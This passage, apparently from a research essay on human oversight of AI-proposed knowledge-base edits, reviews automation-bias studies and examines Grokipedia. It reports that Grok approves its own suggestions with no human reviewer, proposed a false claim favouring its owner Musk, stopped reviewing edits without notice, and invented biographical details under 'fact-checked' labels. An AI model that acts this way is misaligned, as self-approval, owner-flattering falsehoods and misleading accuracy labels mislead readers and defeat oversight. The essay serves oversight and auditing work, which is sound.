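Each suggestion can be treated as a proposed edit, and an engineer's disagreement with it as a flag. Engineers who saw the suggestions caught 44% of the wrong ones and flagged 17% of the correct ones. Engineers who answered without seeing them would have caught 72% and flagged 30%. In the earlier example of 1,000 edits with 200 errors, reviewers who saw the suggestions would miss 112 errors instead of 56, but would wrongly flag 136 correct edits instead of 240. With a catch rate of 44% rather than the assumed 80%,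 a $5 review would pay for itself only if a wrong edit did at least about $120 of damage, up from $66.

Lippolis and colleagues expect suggestions to help more as models improve. A correct suggestion raised accuracy by about 13 points and a wrong one lowered it by 28, so suggestions improve overall accuracy if more than about 69% of them are right. Current models should easily exceed that. But engineers could still catch only 44% of the remaining errors, or even fewer if they check a model less because they trust it. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), people who trusted the AI more used the underlying evidence less, although the effect was small. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

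The engineers were poor judges of whether the suggestions helped. They found the tasks slightly easier with suggestions, and 63% strongly agreed that the suggestions were useful. Only five of the 19 were classed as experts, here meaning professors, so experienced curators might be better at resisting bad advice.

### Reviewers who are unsure of the subject

In an older study that looked at reviewers' confidence, *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)*, Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2024) had language models write definitions for new terms in nine ontologies, mostly biomedical. Curators and ontology editors then scored these and the human-written definitions from 1 to 5, where 3 was acceptable, without knowing which were which.

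The human-written definitions averaged 4.07 overall, compared with 3.63 for GPT-3.5, 3.57 for GPT-4 and 3.39 for a small open model. The gap was smaller on biological accuracy alone, where people scored 4.33 and GPT-3.5 scored 4.06. These models are several generations old, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would write definitions.

The scorers could also rate their confidence in each judgment. When they were very confident, they scored the human definitions clearly higher than the model's. The gap narrowed as their confidence fell and disappeared at the lowest level. Toro and colleagues conclude that less experienced editors are more likely to accept a plausible but flawed definition. They informally call this the "gaslighting effect" because several evaluators said they felt gaslit by the AI.

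That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the data, because Toro and colleagues measured confidence rather than experience. Novices can be confident and wrong, and experts in one branch of biology can be unsure about another. Unsure scorers might also have given everything middling scores, which would shrink the gap even if they weren't fooled. The correlation between confidence and the gap was 0.97, but the confidence scale had only five levels.

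Even so, a reviewer's doubt seems useful. The 19 engineers chose "I don't know" almost only on questions they found hard. Curation software could let unsure reviewers pass an edit to a colleague who knows the subject better, instead of making them approve or reject it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly recommends assigning oversight to people with the expertise to evaluate the output.

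### When a model scored 0.97 and people scored 0.68

A study at Amazon seems to show that human review is unnecessary for at least some decisions. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (Itoku, Theil and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores of 0.97 for a model and 0.68 for human annotators at deciding whether one concept is essential to another. For example, verbal communication is essential to mentoring, while written communication is only sometimes necessary.

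Four annotators independently labeled 973 pairs of concepts, and all four agreed on only 22% of them. They discussed the other pairs for about 50 hours, during which they adopted a stricter rule that counted a concept as "required" only if it was always necessary. The labels they settled on became the answer key.

The score of 0.68 compares the annotators' first answers with this key, so it partly measures how far those answers were from a rule the annotators hadn't yet agreed on. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the finished rule and reached 0.97 with detailed instructions and 200 examples labeled according to the key. A fair comparison would have given new annotators the same instructions and examples.

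The figure of 0.97 also needs some care, because it is the model's F1 for "not required" alone, and a program that always gave that answer would score 0.90. The model's answers differed from the key on 16 of the 324 test pairs, and its F1 for "required" was 0.87. Averaged over both labels, its F1 is about 0.92, which is still very good.

Itoku and colleagues then asked whether the model or the answer key was right in the 16 cases where they disagreed. The original annotators reread these cases together with the model's reasoning and agreed with the model every time. If they were right, the model made no mistakes on the test set, except perhaps where it and the key were both wrong.

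But the annotators had read an argument for only one side. They spent about a minute on each case, mostly reading, whereas they had originally discussed each one for four minutes before agreeing on a label. The engineers in the previous study often accepted a model's wrong suggestions, so the annotators may have agreed with the model in all 16 cases because it reasoned well, because they deferred to it, or both. In seven of the cases, the model had rated the concept "usually" necessary and the annotators had decided on "always", a distinction so fine that a fluent explanation could easily have swayed them. New annotators could have settled this by reading an argument for each label without knowing which one the model had chosen.

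Even without the rejudging, the study shows that a model can closely follow a standard that people have worked out. It also shows how inconsistent individual reviewers are without one, which is a problem for expert approval. Reviewers can disagree even on a narrow question. In *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026), three people judged whether a passage supported each of 1,000 triples. Agreement between each pair of people was 0.62 to 0.69, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other, at 0.64 to 0.70.

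### Showing the source without the verdict

Reviewers do better when they see evidence instead of a model's explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) gave 162 members of the public a table of facts that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the entries were deliberately wrong, such as one that gave a study's location as Canada instead of Scotland. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to each entry, and the third saw only a model's explanation.

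| What people could see | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Catch rate (approx.) | False-alarm rate (approx.) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full article | 46 seconds | 86% | 74% | 9% |
| Three relevant paragraphs | 33 seconds | 83% | 81% | 16% |
| A model's explanation | 25 seconds | 81% | 40% | 2% |

The last two columns are calculated from the accuracy and acceptance rates that Irons and colleagues report, assuming that exactly 30% of the entries were wrong. Overall accuracy hardly differed between the groups, but people who read explanations caught only about half as many errors. They accepted 86.5% of the entries, although only 70% were correct.

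The explanations were more misleading than those from a genuine check would be. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer, but they prompted that AI to justify the answer whether or not it was right. Although the AI sometimes pointed out the error anyway, the prompt makes the experiment a harsh test of explanations in general. It is still a reasonable test of designs like Evo-DKD, in which the model justifies every edit it proposes.

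For entries that summarized several parts of an article, such as its main finding, people were most accurate with the full text, not the three paragraphs. A curator may need only a short passage to check a place name, but should be able to open the whole paper to check a definition.

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people and an AI fact-checker judge 1,918 sentences written by Gemini. The AI judged 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of the people. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Letting people decide only those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This is good evidence for selective review when a model's confidence is fairly reliable.

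Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of reviewers different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Search results with selected quotations raised individual accuracy from 71% to 79% when the AI's verdict was right and didn't lower it when the verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made reviewers significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Reviewers who saw only the search results and quotations raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%.

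The evidence helped less as people gained practice. When Jain and colleagues later tested the same pool of people again, participants' unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the evidence no longer helped measurably. Showing them the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Professional curators have far more practice, so they may gain little from a model's help, and seeing its verdicts may still make them less accurate.

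Another way to limit deference is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's advice. Jain and colleagues cite experiments by Buçinca and others in which this reduced overreliance. This is harder with edits, because an edit is itself a suggestion and reviewers have to see it to judge it. Software could still show the source before the edit, and hide the model's explanation and any automated verdicts until the reviewer has decided. A reviewer who had just read that Ozempic helps "diabetic patients" would be more likely to notice that the triple left out the patients.

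### When proposals arrive faster than people can read

All these experiments gave people time to look at each item. In *Moratorium*, the computer scientist Donald Knuth (2026) describes a case where the reviewer doesn't have enough time. For more than fifty years, he has invited readers to report errors in his books, which include *The Art of Computer Programming*. Readers using language models now send reports much faster than he can check them, so he won't look at any report submitted after November 25, 2026, until he has posted an updated list of known errors for the book concerned.

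Knuth wants to take personal responsibility for getting everything right, so he doesn't accept reports without checking them. The halt keeps bad corrections out of his books but leaves some real errors in them for longer. In a random sample he took, the vast majority of recent reports repeated problems that other readers had already found. A good duplicate search would remove much of the work of checking reports without having to judge whether any of them is correct.

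Most organizations keep accepting changes and review them less thoroughly. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that had set out to double its engineers' output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, proposed code changes roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle.

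| Share of code changes | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say about it, but if people had read the extra changes as closely as before, they would probably have commented on more of them.

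The loss of review didn't visibly reduce code quality. Engineers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and AI-written changes weren't followed by more bug fixes than new features. He et al. are cautious about concluding that much of the lost review was unnecessary, because these measures miss many defects and the effects may take longer to appear. Errors in a knowledge base would be even harder to notice, since faulty code often crashes or fails a test, while a false statement about a drug can remain for years without causing any visible fault.

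Other code reviewers report the same pressure. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% said they had more changes to review since AI-written ones became common. In academic publishing, *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that were probably invented, which reviewers would have caught by looking them up.

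The best available figure directly linking speed to mistakes comes from radiology. *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the speed at which radiologists read scans raises the risk of overlooking something by 25%. If the same were true of edits, a reviewer who normally missed 20% of errors would miss 25% at double speed, but would still catch nearly 90% more errors per hour. Moderate haste is therefore better than leaving half the edits unread, but it becomes dangerous if the queue grows so long that people approve edits without reading them.

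An organization can prevent this by limiting how many edits a model may propose. *Flow-by-Flow* mentions a preprint server that now limits each person to two submissions a month. A limit also gives the model's designers a reason to send the most valuable edits first.

### Planting errors to measure attention

A knowledge base can have few error reports and still be inaccurate. In *Recent News* (2026), Knuth lists difficult exercises in which nobody has found a mistake and says the most likely reason is that nobody has checked them carefully. He asks readers to write to him if they have checked one and believe it is completely correct. He also mentions that a friend, with Claude's help, only recently found a serious bug in a program he put online around 2001.

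Approval records can give some warning that reviewers have stopped reading closely. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. Shorter reviews could also mean that reviewers have become more skilled.

A more direct method is to slip known errors into the review queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes this for companies whose AI agents do much of their work, to measure how many planted flaws get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. For a knowledge base, the software would record each reviewer's decision on a planted edit and then keep the edit out of the knowledge base.

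Measuring a reviewer's catch rate requires a fair number of planted errors. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20, the estimated rate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 56% to 94%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. Several curators could share the 100 errors if the aim is to test the process and not each person.

Planted errors must resemble the model's real ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors planted in research papers. The first versions were so basic that the models found them at once. Making better ones often meant deleting something, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure. For a knowledge base, a good planted error might be a true statement with an important restriction removed, along with the kind of fluent justification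 the model normally writes.

The queue should also include edits known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted error. If a reviewer catches a larger share of the planted errors but also rejects a larger share of the correct edits, they may just have become more suspicious.

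## Grokipedia, an encyclopedia whose model approved its own edits

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia, in October 2025 as a rival to Wikipedia. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles and decides which changes to make, so there are no human reviewers to test with planted errors. With more than 6 million articles by August 2026, Grokipedia is the largest public example of a model editing its own knowledge base. Because readers can see some of Grok's decisions, it is also a test of whether outsiders can audit such a system and get its mistakes corrected.

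### From suggestion to published edit

DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, describe how a reader's edit gets into an article. The reader highlights a passage and fills in a form, and the suggestion is labeled "in review" and joins a queue. Grok then approves or rejects it. Once an approved change is in the article, the label becomes "implemented". Each article has a public log of suggestions and their outcomes.

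Grok also writes an explanation of its decisions, according to *Wikipedia and Grokipedia* (Hadad, Loru and colleagues, 2026). A Wikipedia editor who had submitted more than 100 suggestions told the journalist Savage that a person proposes a change, cites sources and tries to persuade the AI (*Fixing Grokipedia’s Fake News*, 2026).

Grok can also suggest edits and reviews those suggestions itself, much as the model in Evo-DKD can judge its own edits. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports on an analysis by the Tow Center, a journalism research center at Columbia University. Grok's suggestions rose sharply in December 2025 and came to make up more than three-quarters of the total. Grok accepted about two-thirds of its own suggestions and 70% of those from people.

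DiResta and Robertson later put Grok's share of suggestions lower, at 57.8%. They studied mostly popular articles, which probably attract more suggestions from readers, and their data included several months when Grok made no suggestions.

Some of Grok's rejections look like sensible editing. When Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez refused an interview with the Fox News host Jesse Watters, Grok suggested adding this to her article. It then rejected the suggestion because it would "dilute focus on notable events with transient social media engagement".

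Another suggestion was false. On January 31, 2026, Grok proposed adding to the article about Musk, its owner, that the files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein had never mentioned Musk. A batch released the day before had mentioned him several times. CJR doesn't report whether Grok accepted the suggestion, so it is unclear whether the review stopped it.

### Why a 70% acceptance rate could mean anything

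The acceptance rates don't measure how accurate the accepted edits were. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 suggestions are wrong, and compare three reviewers who each accept 670.

| How the reviewer decides | Wrong edits accepted | Correct edits accepted | Accepted-error share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rejects every wrong edit and 130 trivial ones | 0 | 670 | 0% |
| Chooses at random | 134 | 536 | 20% |
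| Rejects only correct edits | 200 | 470 | 30% |

All three have an acceptance rate of 67%, about the same as Grok's rate for its own suggestions. Reviewers also reject edits for reasons other than accuracy. The Ocasio-Cortez suggestion was true, and Shanto and colleagues found that rejected edits on Stack Overflow were often trivial rather than harmful.

Grok's slightly lower approval rate for its own suggestions than for readers' doesn't prove that it reviews its own work strictly. Its suggestions might have been worse, or more often about news of brief interest. A fairer test would submit the same suggestions twice, once as Grok's and once as a reader's, and compare the decisions.

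To estimate accuracy, someone would have to compare a random sample of accepted edits with reliable sources. The Tow Center's archive of Grok's decisions from the first few months would be a good place to start. Neither CJR nor DiResta and Robertson report such a check, but they describe the logs as a mixture of genuine corrections, spam, vandalism and attempts to slant articles politically.

### How outsiders found that editing had stopped

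Grok stopped approving or rejecting suggested edits around April 24, 2026, and xAI didn't announce it. DiResta noticed that some suggestions had been waiting for more than six weeks, though Grok had previously decided within minutes. At first she and Robertson wondered whether it was avoiding sensitive topics, so they submitted a dull and easily verified fact, that SpaceX had gone public in June. Other readers had already suggested the same thing, and Grok didn't decide on any of these suggestions.

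A few stuck suggestions could have reflected a problem with only those articles, so the researchers needed many more articles, preferably popular ones. Grokipedia publishes no ranking, but its search box lists the most viewed articles whose titles contain a given word. By entering the 10,000 most common title words, the researchers collected more than 300,000 articles. They analyzed the 225,496 suggestions on 34,519 of these articles and found that Grok had not accepted or rejected any in the previous three months. On the article about ChatGPT, for example, 12 suggestions were submitted on April 24, and Grok approved them all that day, but it had approved none submitted since.

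Grok could still have been changing articles outside the public queue. To check, the researchers compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after April 24, and the main text was identical in every case. If even 1% of all articles had changed, a random sample of that size would have had a 99% chance of including at least one changed article. The archived articles weren't a random sample, but they were probably more popular than average and so more likely to need updates.

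By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting for a decision. Readers had submitted an average of 216 a week since the halt, or about 3,200 in total. If both figures cover the same articles, roughly three-quarters of the backlog was older than the halt, so Grok may have been leaving some suggestions undecided well before April.

DiResta and Robertson don't think a surge of low-quality suggestions caused the halt. In their data, 97% of suggestions were labeled as updated information, and Grok had approved 76.5% of these before it stopped. This supports their view less than it seems to, because a false claim can also have that label. Better evidence is that Grok's own suggestions had already stopped in stages between March and mid-April, which points to a decision or a fault inside xAI.

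In *Grokipedia's Deafening Silence with Renée DiResta* (Klonick, DiResta and Patja, 2026), DiResta says that after her article came out, Grok posted on X that Grokipedia had accepted no edits since April. The post seemed to confirm her reporting, but she wondered whether Grok was only repeating what she had published. Asking a model about its own records is a poor way to audit them if the model may be repeating the auditor's findings.

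Editing has since resumed. On September 30, the Turkish technology site CHIP Online reported in *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) that Grok had started to recheck some articles and process readers' suggestions again. *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026) also dates the restart to late September, about five months after the halt. It is unclear whether Grok has gone back to the suggestions that were waiting.

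Grokipedia still had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June, during the halt. An analysis from March had found about 356,000 citations to it in answers from other AI systems, mostly ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with about 25 million to Wikipedia. People who read answers that cited Grokipedia had even less chance than its visitors of learning that it had stopped updating.

### Accepted edits that turned into rejections

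Past entries in the log also changed. DiResta and Robertson compared the Tow Center's archive with the live site and found that many suggestions marked "accepted" in the archive were now marked "rejected" on the site. The archive had ten approved suggestions from Grokipedia's launch week for the article on the actress Prunella Scales. The site now labelled nine of them "rejected", although their contents appeared to be in the article.

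The likely cause was a rewrite of the whole encyclopedia on March 14. Grokipedia ties each reader's suggestion to the passage the reader highlighted. After the rewrite, the software could no longer find many of those passages, so it changed the suggestions to "rejected" with the message "Highlighted section not found".

This was probably an accident, but it makes the log less reliable as evidence. A reader who made a good correction would now see that Grok had rejected it. Acceptance rates calculated from the live site would be too low, and the 76.5% above may be as well. It might also be impossible to tell from the current log whether Grok accepted the claim about Musk and the Epstein files, since a rejection there could date from January or from the rewrite.

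A better log would never change an old entry. When an approved passage disappeared, the log would keep the dated approval and add a second entry. It would also link each decision to the full article before and after the edit, so that an auditor could see what had changed without relying on a label. Version control ordinarily provides these features, and Karpathy's small wiki already has it.

Another gap is that a log of suggestions records only proposed changes to particular passages. Even a perfect log is little use if the operator can replace the text by another route. The rewrite altered many articles at once, and the researchers had to infer it from the broken links.

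Outsiders could detect the relabeling only because the Tow Center had made its own copies of a public feed of edits, which xAI couldn't alter. The feed was running on January 12 but returned an error by March 5. Nobody outside a company would have such copies for its private knowledge base, so the company would need to send its edit log to a separate system that neither the model nor its operators can edit.

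### Who can undo a bad edit

On Wikipedia, anyone who finds a false sentence can usually remove it and restore the earlier version. The article's history shows who made each change, and editors argue about changes on a public discussion page. Somebody may reverse the correction, but that reversal is public too, and no single reviewer has the final word. Almost a million people edit Wikipedia each year, according to CJR.

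A reader who wants an error on Grokipedia corrected can only ask Grok. If Grok wrote the false sentence and still assesses it as true, it can reject the correction, and the reader has no editor to appeal to. Gildersleve (2025), in *Grokipedia falls flat, but AI is already rewriting Wikipedia's future*, also criticizes the site's closed design and its lack of many of Wikipedia's interactive functions.

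Openness alone doesn't make Wikipedia accurate, because vandals can edit it too and a determined group can wear down an opponent. But when editors reverse each other's changes, other readers can see where people disagree. Hadad and colleagues found that Grok was more likely to rewrite a Wikipedia article if editors had recently reversed each other's changes to it. On those topics, Grokipedia's readers get one version of a disputed account and no longer see the dispute.

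Wikipedia also has far stricter rules about text from language models. DiResta and Robertson write that it blocks AI submissions. According to Adair, its editors are still debating how and when to use AI, and he thinks AI could help them find obscure details. An editor could ask a model for sources that an article lacks, read them, and write the missing information themselves. That would keep the speed of an automated search and leave a person responsible for the result.

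Grokipedia depends on a few people more than its size suggests. Thirteen users made 42.6% of the suggestions from people, and one of them submitted more than 8,000. During the halt, these volunteers were still finding mistakes but could not fix them. By contrast, if ten experienced Wikipedia editors took five months off, the others could carry on editing.

### What checks of the articles found

Grokipedia's overall accuracy overstates how well Grok writes and checks articles, because so much of the site's text came from Wikipedia. Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites* found that more than half of its entries largely followed Wikipedia's, often word for word. Hadad and colleagues found that the most viewed articles were more likely than others to be exact copies.

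A review by the fact-checking site PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's articles were less reliable where Grok had changed Wikipedia's text (Tuquero, 2025, *Musk's AI-powered Grokipedia*). The new text had no references, had citations that didn't support it, or introduced misleading claims or opinions. Many of these articles were labeled as fact-checked by Grok.

Saeed and Razniewski compared Grokipedia with the encyclopedia that GPT-5-mini wrote from memory, using the topics of Wikipedia's 1,000 most edited articles. They checked claims from both against Wikipedia and, separately, against other websites.

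| | Supported | Refuted | Unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grokipedia, checked against Wikipedia | 79.1% | 1.8% | 19.1% |
| GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, checked against Wikipedia | 86.0% | 0.8% | 13.3% |
| Grokipedia, checked against other websites | 73.4% | 1.7% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5-mini's encyclopedia, checked against other websites | 76.3% | 0.7% | 23.0% |

Grokipedia's worse result is surprising because it had copied so much of its wording from Wikipedia. Saeed and Razniewski suspect that Grok sometimes confused people or things with similar names when it rewrote material it had found. Length may be another reason. Grokipedia's articles averaged 7,376 words, compared with 2,016 for the other encyclopedia, so they probably included more minor details that the sources neither confirm nor refute.

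Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact, found that Grokipedia's article about him had merged his life with that of a baseball player of the same name, who died in 2002. The article described 19 years in minor league baseball and a spell managing the Chicago White Sox in 1970, followed by Adair's own career in journalism. Errors like this are hard for a citation check to catch, because a newspaper report about the ballplayer does support each claim about baseball.

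A second article, about Adair the journalist, had 32 errors in 5,600 words, or about one every 175 words. Grok seemed to have made up seven of the details. Wikipedia's article about him has 700 words and no errors. Adair knows his own life, so he is an unusually good judge, but one biography can't establish an error rate for millions of articles. His case does suggest that the refuted share in the table is too low, since Wikipedia's 700-word article could hardly have contradicted all 32 errors.

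In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta quotes Indicator's finding that 85.3% of Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects cite at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable. The figure for Wikipedia is 53%. Nearly 22% of Grokipedia's articles relied on a blacklisted source, compared with 2% of Wikipedia's.

Article length may explain part of the first gap. If 2% of all citations were unreliable, about 45% of articles with 30 citations would contain at least one, compared with 87% of articles with 100. The same difference in length would raise the share of articles with a blacklisted source from 2% to only about 7%, so length can't explain most of the second gap. These counts rely on Wikipedia's judgment of which sources are reliable, which Musk disputes. But Wikipedia's co-founder Sanger, in *Grokipedia*, also traced several of the errors he found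 to bad sources, and he thought Grok failed to question a source when others contradicted it.

Grokipedia and Wikipedia differ less in political slant than the publicity suggests. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites earlier research that found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, though Grokipedia was modestly but consistently to the right of Wikipedia. Hadad and colleagues found that the two usually described the same people and relationships, but Grokipedia used more language about conflict on some topics.

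Many of these results are from the first version of Grokipedia, which had wordier articles than version 0.2. They also mainly cover text that Grok wrote or copied in bulk, so they can't show whether the later edits improved or worsened the articles.

### What Grokipedia does well

Before the halt, a typical suggestion received a decision in about three minutes. That speed benefits people whose biographies contain false statements, particularly as Wikipedia's rules prohibit people from editing articles about themselves. Wikipedia's article about Adair had no errors, but he thought it dwelt on trivial events and passed over larger ones, and he couldn't change it.

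Many of the suggestions Grok accepted were genuine corrections, though nobody has counted how many. Grok also finds material that human editors miss. DiResta described her own biography as two-thirds fantastic and one-third insane, and said the good part went much deeper than anything Wikipedia would have. The insane part included a claim about 22 million tweets, which she tried to get corrected. She thinks many other entries are solid, and she and Robertson argue that an AI-assisted encyclopedia could cover more subjects in more depth, particularly if people had a role in it.

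The speed of automated editing helps only while the system is running. SpaceX went public on June 12, but its Grokipedia article still didn't mention this when DiResta and Robertson published their findings on August 5. On Wikipedia, any reader could have added the news on June 12.

### Faults that another operator could avoid

xAI was at fault for the unannounced halt. Knuth also stopped reviewing corrections to his books, but he announced it and explained what would have to happen before he started again. Without hiring any reviewers, xAI could have put a notice on every article with the date of the last update, and kept the public feed and a log that preserved Grok's original decisions.

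The operator is also mostly responsible for the choice of sources. If xAI had employed people, even experts, to approve every edit and told them to trust the same websites, they would probably have approved many of the same claims.

Automation can make an owner's influence easier to use and harder to notice. CJR cites a New York Times analysis that found Musk had changed Grok's responses in individual cases. An owner who wants different decisions from hundreds of human editors has to tell them, and some may object or talk to a reporter. With a single model, one change to its instructions could affect every decision, and the public log would show only the results. Publishing Grok's instructions and the date of each change would reduce this problem. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, argues that Grokipedia is less a successor to Wikipedia than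 a return to an older way of controlling knowledge.

Other faults would remain even with a careful operator. Grok confused two people called Bill Adair, and its own fact-check didn't catch the mistake. A stronger model, or a separate one with better sources, would make fewer such errors. But if it wrongly rejected someone's correction, that person could still ask only the model to reconsider.

Letting readers appeal to a person would help with this and needn't take much time. Readers made about 95,000 of the suggestions that DiResta and Robertson counted. If Grok rejected 30% of them and readers appealed every rejection, there would be about 28,500 appeals. At five minutes each, one person could decide them all in about 2,400 hours, a little over a year of full-time work. Reading all 6 million articles at ten minutes each would take a million hours.
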